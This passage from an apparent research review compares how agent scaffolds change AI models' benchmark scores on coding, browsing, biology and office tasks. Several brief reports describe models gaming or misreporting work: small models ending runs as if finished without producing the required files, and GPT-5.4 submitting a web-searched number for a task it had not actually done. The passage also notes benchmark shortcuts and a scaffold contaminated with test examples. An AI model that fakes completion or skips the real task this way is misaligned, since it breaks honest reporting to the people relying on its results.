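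Arjmandi's first results had the opposite fault, because the software counted cached tokens twice for deepagents but not for the vendors' scaffolds. After correcting this, Arjmandi estimated that deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The corrected Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 attempts have no usage record. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold incurred the missing costs.

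Token use or cost per solved task often differs by a factor of two or three in the more careful comparisons. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute imec, reports costs of $0.35 to $0.70 per solved task, depending on the combination of model and scaffold.

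### When budgets are limited

Most of these experiments gave agents enough tokens and time to finish. Under a tighter budget, a scaffold that uses more tokens or time can solve fewer problems. Liu and Han illustrated this by rescoring finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting an attempt as a failure if its output exceeded about 7,900 tokens.

| Percentage solved | No budget | About 7,900 output tokens |
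|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7 | 53.5 |
| OpenCode | 82.9 | 49.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7 | 33.7 |

The gap grew from 0.2 points to almost 20. The calculation probably overstates the effect of a real budget, since an agent told its limit might work more efficiently.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited the model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. Changing how the scaffold shortened old tool results raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a much larger context window, the two versions of the scaffold scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models at four context sizes and also found that managing the context helped more as the window shrank, mainly by preventing runs from overflowing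 it.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Arjmandi stopped each attempt after 20 minutes. With Opus 4.8, deepagents hit this limit in 32 of 160 attempts, while the vendor's scaffold hit it in one. Eleven of the 32 had already produced a correct patch, so a user who accepted only finished work would have rated deepagents lower. A longer limit might have raised its score.

A cheaper scaffold also allows more attempts for the same money. With GLM-5.3-Flash, one attempt in Claude Code cost as much as three and a half in OpenCode. If the project's tests can be used to identify a correct patch, three attempts in OpenCode will probably solve more problems than one in Claude Code. The gain would be smaller than if the attempts were independent, because an agent that fails a problem once tends to fail it again.

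## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models improve

In 2024 a better interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points over a plain shell, whereas good scaffolds now often produce nearly the same score with recent models. Developers sometimes call this saturation, but the word covers two different claims:

- Fixed-model saturation: with one model, further work on the scaffold adds little.
- Cross-model saturation: the same scaffold adds less to a strong model than to a weak one.

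More elaborate scaffolds can bring diminishing returns without scaffold gains shrinking as models improve, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a plain scaffold, a good one and an elaborate one score 20%, 40% and 41% with an old model, and 60%, 80% and 81% with a new one. The elaborate scaffold was barely worth building for either model, since it adds only 1 point over the good one, but the good scaffold adds 20 points over the plain one with both models.

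Cross-model saturation matters more than fixed-model saturation for a compute-based forecast. If scaffolds add almost nothing to very capable models, a forecaster can leave them out of the calculation. Fixed-model saturation doesn't justify leaving them out, because a new model may create new opportunities for scaffold developers.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether scaffold gains level off when the model stays the same. The study ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding product, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified problems twice. The solve rate did not rise significantly across releases, as Liu and Han noted, and some early releases beat later ones.

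With only fifty problems, one extra success in one run moves a release's average by a full point, but a trend across all the releases draws on 3,500 runs. If reruns disagree on 13% of problems, as they did on Liu and Han's hardest set, each release's average has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone. A steady rise of four points over the whole series would then be statistically significant about 80% of the time. Real ups and downs between releases would make the trend test less sensitive, so it could still have missed a gain of several points.

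The ten-minute limit per problem may also have hidden some improvement, since later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with more new features tended to have higher solve rates (a correlation of 0.438), but the team examined 22 characteristics of the releases, and chance alone would produce at least one correlation that strong about one time in six.

Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI, Google's coding product, so even its early releases had a well-developed scaffold. Scaffolds that start out worse have more room to improve. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started with a scaffold that had only a shell and let an automated process revise it. They then moved the finished scaffold, unchanged, to three other model families, where it raised scores on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points. The gains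 came from tools, memory and the software between the model and its tools, while the system prompt contributed little. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) also describes scaffold work that raised Claude's performance well above its baseline on web design and long coding jobs. With the model held fixed, scaffold gains seem to level off once the scaffold is already good at a familiar kind of task.

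### Smaller gains on issue repair

The main evidence for cross-model saturation comes from *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper first uses scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to calculate how much higher three scaffolds scored than mini-SWE-agent with the same model. The table gives these gains in percentage points, with logits in brackets. "Tools" is the leaderboard's name for one of the scaffolds.

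| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.6 (0.39) | 4.1 (0.18) | – |
| OpenHands | 13.6 (0.57) | 5.5 (0.25) | – |
| Tools | 10.4 (0.43) | 7.5 (0.35) | 5.6 (0.27) |

The gains shrink in logits too, so the ceiling on scores doesn't explain the pattern. But all three gains with Claude 3.7 Sonnet depend on the same mini-SWE-agent score of 52.8%, so an unlucky run would have inflated all of them. The decline also doesn't continue smoothly with later models. In the February 2026 results that Wizwand collected, SWE-agent's lead was 0.38 logits with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 0.02 with Opus 4.5.

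Other cases where scaffold gains seem to shrink as models improve depend on the unit of measurement. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 7.5 percentage points for Inkling and 1.7 for the stronger Kimi K3, but in logits the gaps were much closer, at 0.72 and 0.57. Most of the difference in percentage points comes from Kimi K3 scoring so close to 100%.

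Hu and colleagues also ran their own comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 problems from SWE-Bench Pro. They ranked the models by an independent coding index. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points (18 problems) with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.7 points (eight problems) with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. If the two scaffolds had different results on 15% of problems, each lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

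The DeepSeek results followed a different pattern. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the mid-range models more, and led by only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score was 34.3%, far below any ceiling. Hu and colleagues suggest that models below some threshold are too weak to use a complex scaffold, while strong ones can solve many of the problems without it.

### Larger gains on open-ended work

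The same team found the opposite on two less familiar benchmarks. In ProgramBench, the agent studies a finished program by running it, then writes its own version from scratch. In GitTaskBench, the agent has to work out how to use existing code to accomplish a goal. On 70 of the ProgramBench tasks and all 54 GitTaskBench tasks, OpenCode was better than mini-SWE-agent with the more capable models, but not reliably better with the weaker ones.

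The contrast is clearest for the two strongest models, which also attempted all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent (points) | SWE-Bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.3 |

The models and scaffolds are the same in both columns, so the models' general ability can't explain the difference. Issue repair follows a fairly fixed routine, and developers may have trained their models on many tasks like it. If so, scaffold gains on SWE-bench are small partly because of that training, and we shouldn't expect them to be as small on tasks that are less common in training. This is a problem for extrapolating from coding benchmarks to transformative AI, which would have to do a lot of unfamiliar work.

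### What happens with very small models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four small models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, that fit on one consumer graphics card. They ran each model in five scaffolds on 18 tasks that require the agent to produce files, which a program scored from 0 to 1. Their own scaffold, Mingbird, had the highest average score with every model. Its lead ranged from 0.075 to 0.819, depending on the rival scaffold and the model.

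In 127 of the 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were complete. The share of runs with none of the required files was 6% with Mingbird and 69% with mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, works well with a frontier model, but these small models mostly couldn't operate it.

So scaffolds have huge effects on tiny models. Whether the effects grow or shrink between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters is unclear, and Wang and Huang explain how the design could produce either answer:

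- One scaffold requires a reply format that none of the small models can reliably follow. Its score stays low while the others improve with model size, so the gap between best and worst grows.
- Mingbird and a rival called Goose both reach full marks on eight of the 18 tasks at the top of the range. They can't pull further apart on those tasks, so the gap shrinks.
- The 3.7-billion-parameter model comes from a different family, which creates a peak in the middle.

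Larger studies have these problems too. A researcher who includes a scaffold that only strong models can operate will tend to find that scaffold effects grow with model ability, and one who uses easy tasks will tend to find that the effects shrink.

### Scaffolds that hold strong models back

A scaffold could also make a strong model worse. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this now happens with the leading commercial products. Developers choose the workflows, tool sets, time limits and rules for shortening the history before the model sees the task. The paper argues that these presets help weaker models but restrict frontier ones.

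Their alternative, also called Freehand, gives the model a shell and a prompt of about 200 words. The model sets its own time limit for each command and edits its own history, and a meter shows it its usage so far. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fixed instructions take up about 350 tokens, compared with 15,100 in Codex, which also comes with 23 tools.

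The researchers tested frontier models from three families in five domains, which gave 11 combinations of model and benchmark. Freehand beat the model developer's own scaffold in all 11, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of one side winning all 11 would be about one in a thousand. With lower-tier models, the developers' scaffolds won by 5 to 7 points, according to *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026).

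Even with that reversal, scaffolds still matter for frontier models. Choosing between Freehand and a commercial product changed their scores by 5 points, about as much as it changed the weaker models' scores, but in the opposite direction. The smallest scaffold isn't always the best either, since Freehand also beat one that had only a shell but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. However, Freehand's developers ran the comparison, and new scaffolds often do well in their developers' own tests.

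Alfred and Bob (2026) ran a small independent check in *The harness that decides least wins*, using their own versions of the two designs. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 eight short tasks, twice in each scaffold, for 64 runs in total. The minimal scaffold passed all 32 of its runs and the preset one passed 29. All three failures came on a build that took 35 seconds, when the preset scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds. Haiku, the weaker model, also did better with the minimal scaffold, so the reversal did not appear. The other tasks were easy enough that both models passed them in either scaffold, so a preset could not improve the results.

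*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), a robotics study, found a reversal similar to the one in Freehand. It tested 13 language models that controlled a robot arm, either by commanding its movements directly or with added routines for grasping and placing objects. The routines helped weaker models because the routines succeeded more often than the models' own attempts. The four best models scored lower with the routines, by up to 7.5 points, apparently because the routines hid failures that the models could have seen and corrected. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since these four were the best without the routines, and models that get lucky in one test tend to do worse in a second.

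A separate measure of ability avoids that problem. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared 13 models' scores in their native scaffolds and in a generic one, using results published by the software company Ramp. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index lost fewer points in the generic scaffold, but the index explained only 30% of the variation (*p* = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8, although their index scores were almost the same.

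### The GAIA prediction that failed

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran the most direct test of cross-model saturation. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the prediction that frontier models would depend less on the scaffold than mid-tier models. The experiment used five models and three scaffolds on 139 public questions from Levels 1 and 2 of GAIA, with three attempts at each:

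- ReAct, the usual loop of actions and results.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

A connection fault stopped some runs of Anthropic's models. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold in two ways, first counting the affected Level 2 runs as failures and then excluding them.

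| Gap in percentage points | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as failures | Level 2, faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The Level 1 results fit the prediction well. But on the harder Level 2 questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model tested, scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, the largest gap in the experiment. A regression on all the questions confirmed that scaffold effects differed between models (*p* < 0.0001), and most of the other models gained less than Opus from the two structured scaffolds. Starace therefore rejected the prediction.

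About 18% of Opus's Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater didn't finish. The Opus gap is 14 points if all of them would have failed anyway, and 28 if they would have succeeded as often as the others. The fault that stopped them occurred when the model fetched web pages, so it may have affected harder questions more often. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, which is large even at the low end.

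The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool, while the other two had web search and a text editor. In the regression, Opus gained almost the same amount over ReAct from each of those two, 1.20 and 1.29 logits. We can't tell how much of that gain came from the tools and how much from the planning. When we compare only the two scaffolds with the same tools, Haiku, the weakest model, shows the clearest effect at Level 1. It scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, well below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater.

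Starace also planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting.

These points don't establish cross-model saturation as a general rule. A missing search tool may have held back the strongest Claude model, and if so, the model couldn't make up for that fault in its scaffold. The result doesn't support the opposite rule either, that stronger models depend more on their scaffolds. At Level 2, with faulty runs left out, the gap averaged 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for the two mid-tier ones. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap. Newer models can still have very large gaps. Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 98.6% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games.

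### Compensating parts and structural parts

It may be possible to reconcile these findings by distinguishing two kinds of scaffold parts. Compensating parts do things the model does badly, such as noticing that it is repeating itself. Structural parts organise the work or control what information the model sees, for example by storing notes or returning search results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Shurui Liu, 2026) suggests that better models make the compensating parts unnecessary, while the structural parts can stay useful.

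One example from Liu's own field is Danus, a team of agents that searches for mathematical proofs. Its successor, Pharos, was redesigned for stronger models and dropped several of Danus's parts, but it kept an elaborate structure, including a board that tracks possible routes to a proof. Pharos running GPT-6 Astra found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in 20 hours without help, while the model alone found none even with expert guidance. This is a single case selected by the system's developers, and Pharos may have used far more inference compute than the model alone did.

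This reconciliation explains several of the other results. Grasping routines help only models that are bad at grasping. A ReAct agent without a search tool can't look up information, and a better model doesn't by itself change that. Lin and colleagues' gains came from tools and memory, which transferred between model families. Repeated actions were a problem in AutoGPT, and in Wang and Huang's study, removing a rule that blocks them lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the rule, that model produced no files on eight of 18 tasks.

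Context management fits less well. Hu and colleagues built a scaffold from separate parts and tested each on ProgramBench with two strong models:

| Change from mini-SWE-agent (points) | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents designed for the task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Compression made both models worse, even though it should be a structural part. It kept only short previews of long outputs and shortened the history when it grew too long. Agents using it took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so they may have lost track of requirements or stopped too early. But Lewis and Fan et al. both found that managing the context helps when the context window is small. Its value seems to depend on how much the agent has to remember and how much fits in the window. Freehand also separates the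 ability to shorten the history, which it keeps, from the decision of when and how to do so, which it leaves to the model.

Tools don't fit neatly into either category. Fan and colleagues compared a set of predefined tools with a plain shell and found that the tools helped Nemotron-3 30B much more than Nemotron-3 120B, which gained only 1.6% on SWE-bench and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench. The tools compensated for a bad habit in the smaller model. With only a shell, it kept calling tools that it had learned in training but that the scaffold didn't have, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended this way. On ProgramBench, however, similar file tools raised the scores of two much stronger models by about four points.

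This makes the reconciliation too easy to defend, because its supporters can wait to see whether a part keeps helping, then call it structural if it does and compensating if it doesn't. To test the idea, researchers would have to classify each part in advance, then switch it on and off with both weak and strong models. Hu and colleagues tested components on only two models of similar strength, so their results can't show how the value of any part changes as models improve. Guessing at that change is risky, because in *Harness-Zero*, having a second agent correct the first one's steps helped strong models and harmed the weakest.

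Wang and Huang came closest to a proper test. They designed Mingbird around six completion checks, which stop a small model from declaring a task finished when the files are missing or wrong. Because the checks are meant to compensate for a model's weaknesses, they should have helped the smallest models most. Switching off all six changed the average score by at most 0.12, and the change was not statistically significant at any of the four model sizes.

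## Benchmarks where the scaffold changes the result

In most of the coding experiments above, switching between good scaffolds made little difference, and METR found no clear difference on its own tasks. The best evidence that scaffolds matter as much as models comes from other benchmarks, where a new scaffold has nearly doubled a model's score or changed which of two models scored higher.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

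Researchers at Princeton built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) because nobody had compared most models on the same benchmark in the same scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The tasks include programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service.

Most of HAL's scaffolds are specialists, each written for one benchmark. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts about reproducing the results of scientific papers. The HAL team also wrote a generalist scaffold, which uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark and has the model act by writing Python code. Specialists scored higher than the generalist in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing papers, and in 11 of 12 on a 50-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist was cheaper in 20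 of these 24 comparisons, so it may have scored lower because it did less work.

Zhang and colleagues point out that on the SWE-bench subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. But Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on the full Verified set even in the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Its gap on the subset therefore probably arose because the generalist was unusually bad at fixing code, not because SWE-agent was unusually good.

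### Testing the regression

Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in HAL scores than the choice of model did, once they controlled for price and benchmark. They converted the scores to logits and predicted them from the logarithm of the price and a separate constant for each benchmark. They then compared how much the fit improved when they added a constant for each model with how much it improved when they added one for each scaffold instead. When they added both sets, the order made little difference, because models and scaffolds explained mostly different parts of the variation.

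The benchmark constants have to come first because most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark. Without them, a scaffold would seem better just because it was used on an easy benchmark. But running on only one benchmark also gives scaffolds an advantage that the benchmark constants don't remove. A specialist scaffold's constant has to fit only that benchmark, while a model's constant has to fit its results on every benchmark, so it can't reflect that a model is excellent at programming and poor at browsing. The regression therefore compares the models' average effects across benchmarks with scaffold effects that are mostly specific to one benchmark.

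Controlling for price may hide part of the models' effect, because strong models tend to cost more, but HAL's prices don't follow quality closely. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 12 times as much per input token as GPT-5, yet it offered the best accuracy for its price on only one of eight benchmarks. When a strong model is cheap, controlling for price makes its effect look larger. Scaffolds also change the price, so the control can hide part of their effect too. We can't tell from the published result which way the overall bias goes.

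Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. They mostly compare specialists with HAL's generalist, and a worse baseline would have made every specialist look better. The specialists may also be overfitted to their benchmarks. The HAL team found an extreme case when analyzing its logs, where a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench contained examples from the test itself. The team excluded that scaffold's results.

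In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the cost of reaching the same accuracy differs by up to 100 times between scaffolds. They equate this gap to roughly two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. But the analysis compares price-performance frontiers, which show the best accuracy that any tested model achieved at each price in a given scaffold, so the two costs may come from different models. The HAL paper's example of a ninefold cost difference has the same problem, since it compares GPT-5 in one web-browsing scaffold ($171) with Claude Sonnet 4 in another ($1,577).

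### A second analysis without price

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed a larger version of the HAL data, with 29,923 attempts, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counted each reasoning setting as a separate model. It modelled whether each attempt succeeded, rather than average scores, and did not control for price. Across all nine benchmarks, models and scaffolds were equally likely to be the larger source of variance. Scaffolds' lead in the first analysis therefore seems to depend on how the analysis is done. However, two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to measure the scaffold variance precisely, so the second analysis doesn't show that the two are equal.

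Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds would agree about which models are better. With many tasks, their measure is approximately

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ)

where σ²ₘ is the variance of the models' average ability and σ²ₘₛ is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. It ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.15, the match between model and scaffold matters more than five times as much as the model's general ability. The estimate is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. Adding more tasks would barely improve a ranking of models by ability. Even an infinite number would raise its reliability by at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmark would still have only two or three scaffolds.

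The high agreement on CORE-Bench Hard is surprising because Gundlach and colleagues found a negative rank correlation between CORE-Agent and Claude Code on the same benchmark. But Claude Code ran only Claude models in that comparison, while Hardy and colleagues' estimate covers 34 models.

### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

In CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a published paper's code and data, has to make the code run, and answers questions about the results. In December 2025 the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 78% with a Claude Code scaffold submitted by researcher Nicholas Carlini. Other Claude models' scores differed less between the two scaffolds, and one model scored lower with Claude Code.

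| Percentage correct | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | About 42 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

Of the six pairs of models in this table, four change order between the scaffolds, and three of those involve Opus 4.1.

The near-doubling from 42% to 78% came before any changes to the grading. Carlini had also found grading errors. For example, the automatic grader rejected answers with tiny numerical differences, and some questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that was impossible, which raised Claude Code's score from 78% to 95%. These corrections account for 17 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, or about a third of the gain (about half in logits).

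This calculation leaves out how much the corrections would have helped CORE-Agent. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found errors in 15 of the tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. They built a corrected version with 39 tasks, ten of them new.

| Percentage correct, corrected version | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
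| Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

After the corrections, Opus 4.5's gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank from 36 points to under 8, a difference of three tasks. The tasks changed as well as the grading, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to better grading. The remaining gap may be partly due to reasoning, which was on for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code.

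GPT-5.4, however, solved 37 tasks in Codex and only 20 in CORE-Agent, with the same reasoning setting. One task it failed in CORE-Agent was to rerun a program that classifies data. The scaffold had broken the links to the data, which pointed to a folder that didn't exist. Instead of repairing them, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, it hit a different error on the same task, found the cause and fixed it. Opus 4.6 met a similar fault in CORE-Agent but recreated the links and got the right answer, so the failure depended on the model as well as the scaffold.

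Across all the runs, agents that fixed the cause of an error and kept the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents fixed the original code 82% of the time in Codex and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent. Harder tasks probably lead to more rewrites, but the gap was about as large on the 26 tasks where agents tried both approaches.

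Nadgir and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5's results in CORE-Agent and OpenCode differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, despite the equal scores. They take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Each agent failed seven tasks, and they shared only one failure. If failures were random, we would expect about 1.3 shared failures, so luck could explain the pattern equally well.

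### A specialist scaffold for biology

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a large scaffold effect in spatial biology, which measures gene activity at different points in a tissue sample. The benchmark has 146 problems taken from real data analyses, and each agent attempted every problem three times.

| Scaffold | Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | Sonnet 4.5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
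| Plain baseline | 38.4% (31.3 to 45.4) | 28.3% (22.2 to 34.4) |
| Claude Code | 48.1% (40.9 to 55.3) | 45.1% (38.0 to 52.2) |
| Latch | 61.7% (55.3 to 68.1) | – |

The gain from the baseline to Latch is 23.3 points (0.95 logits), which is larger than the 18.3-point gap between the best and worst of seven models in the baseline. Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code than the stronger Opus 4.5 did in the baseline.

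The baseline may have been too limited. Opus 4.5 averaged 2.8 steps per task with it, and succeeded more often in longer runs. But a poor baseline can't explain Latch's 13.6-point lead over Claude Code. That lead was largest, at 25.8 points, in quality control, where the agent has to decide which measurements to discard, for example by setting a minimum number of genes per cell. A sensible minimum for some of these datasets is between 5 and 20, but most models used 100 or 200, which suits another kind of biological data. A specialist scaffold can supply such knowledge in its prompts or tools, which may explain part of Latch's lead.

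The company LatchBio created both the benchmark and the winning scaffold, and Opus 4.5 was the only model run in that scaffold. The result therefore needs an independent test, preferably on problems that LatchBio didn't choose.

### When the better model depends on the scaffold

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks involving documents in several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. Opus 4.8 therefore led GLM-5.1 by 0.138 in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.083 in Codex.

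These scores are from each agent's best run out of three. If we instead take the best of three attempts at each task, the gap between Opus 4.8's best and worst scaffolds falls from 0.225 to 0.141. The model therefore scored lower with the weaker scaffolds partly because it was unreliable on tasks it could sometimes do.

Two studies from October 2026 report more reversals. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The table shows the two strongest models' results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks.

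| Tasks solved, out of 63 | OpenHands | openJiuwen | DeepSeek Harness | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 26 | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 34 | 33 | 38 |

Only one run per task counted. If the two models' results were independent, Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands would have a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra's 30-point lead in Pi is almost certainly not chance. The gap between the models changed by 38 points from one scaffold to the other, about three standard errors, so the scaffold clearly affects how far apart they are.

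Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran every agent four times. On 45 SWE-bench problems, Kimi K2.7 beat the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 27 points in OpenCode (48.9% to 22.2%) and lost to it by 16 points in Codex (10.6% to 26.7%). Both gaps are at least two standard errors, even if we assume that four runs of a problem carry no more information than one. The reversal is probably real, although it is among the most extreme of many possible comparisons.

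Reversals may still be uncommon. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which the agents' ranking stayed stable when the scaffolds changed, even though their scores became harder to predict.

### How a scaffold fails one model and not another

Li, Zhou and colleagues read the logs to see why scaffolds suited different models. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in an image, and it wrote an image editor command that didn't close the editor. The Pi scaffold sets no default time limit on commands, so the editor waited for input until the task's 40 minutes ran out, and the run failed. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, checked the image and passed.

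GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, so Pi's lack of a default limit hurt it less. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. Of the 55 runs it ended this way, 48 were Kimi's, all because Kimi had left out a required part of an editing command. This was Kimi's error, but a scaffold with a different editing tool avoided it.

The cause isn't always clear from the logs. On ClawMark, a set of office tasks lasting several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 averaged about 70 points out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in both Codex and Pi. Other models scored over 50 in Codex and Pi, so neither scaffold is generally unsuitable for these tasks. In 40% of its Pi runs, Kimi planned an action at least once without issuing it. However, those runs scored almost the same as the rest, so the missing actions can't explain the low average. Kimi's best attempts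 in Codex and Pi scored barely above its average ones, which suggests that 12 is roughly what an agent gets for accomplishing almost nothing.

Training partly explains mismatches like these. The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the model's steady performance across scaffolds to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. The HAL team suspected that Anthropic had tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code.

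### Why the balance differs between benchmarks

A two-way analysis of variance on the published scores shows how much the relative effects of models and scaffolds vary across benchmarks. The PolyWorkBench row uses best-run scores, and the others use average scores. Each row covers four scaffolds and four to eight models.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 88% | 2% | 10% |
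| VitaBench (customer services) | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| PolyWorkBench (multilingual office work) | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| SWE-bench, 45 problems | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| TUA-Bench (general computer use) | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| LOCA-Bench (planning over long contexts) | 9% | 67% | 23% |

Terminal-Bench 4 has the largest reversal, but also the largest share of variance explained by the model. Five models were tested, and their average scores range from 7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 54% for GPT-6 Astra. On TUA-Bench, the same models average between 57% and 64%, so even modest scaffold effects account for a large share of the variance. Much of the disagreement between studies may come from how similarly their models perform on the chosen tasks.

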